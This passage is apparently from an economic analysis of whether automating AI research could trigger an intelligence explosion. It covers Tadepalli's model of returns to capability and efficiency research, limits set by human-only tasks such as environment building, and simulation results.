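Here r_C is the return to research in capability and r_E the return in efficiency. Each is the number of times capability or efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Neither return can make up for the other. The tasks that only people can do eventually limit more efficient AI, while more capable AI on fixed hardware has to divide its compute among more tasks.

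Environment building fits into this model as a group of research tasks. It would prevent an explosion if people always had to do it, since the human-only share could never fall to zero. In practice the limit might be distant. Tadepalli's formula for the most that research could produce with unlimited AI labor is

L · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is human labor, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a permanent human share of 5% allows about 2,200 times the output of people working alone, and a share of 20% allows about 60 times. Both figures assume that every researcher can move to the remaining tasks. They would be much lower if the work needed particular experts, such as the red-teamers whom Trajectory Labs struggles to hire.

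Environment building can also lag behind the rest of research without stopping an explosion, as long as AI keeps taking over more of it. Tadepalli estimates r_C at 3.45, so the condition for an explosion would still hold if the human-only share shrank at a third of the estimated speed. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate also relies on METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take humans, and a verifier for research taste may be quick to write but very hard to get right.

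Efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, with r_E estimated at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Adding a fixed supply of environments to the research equation, as in the extension above, would push r_E below 1 if environments had a weight over about 6.5%. That threshold is barely above the 5% share of spending that goes to purchased environments, and well below the share that includes data generation.

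Small changes in how the model treats data could therefore decide whether the central case accelerates, but only because that case is so close to the boundary. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else in Tadepalli's model combined, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.
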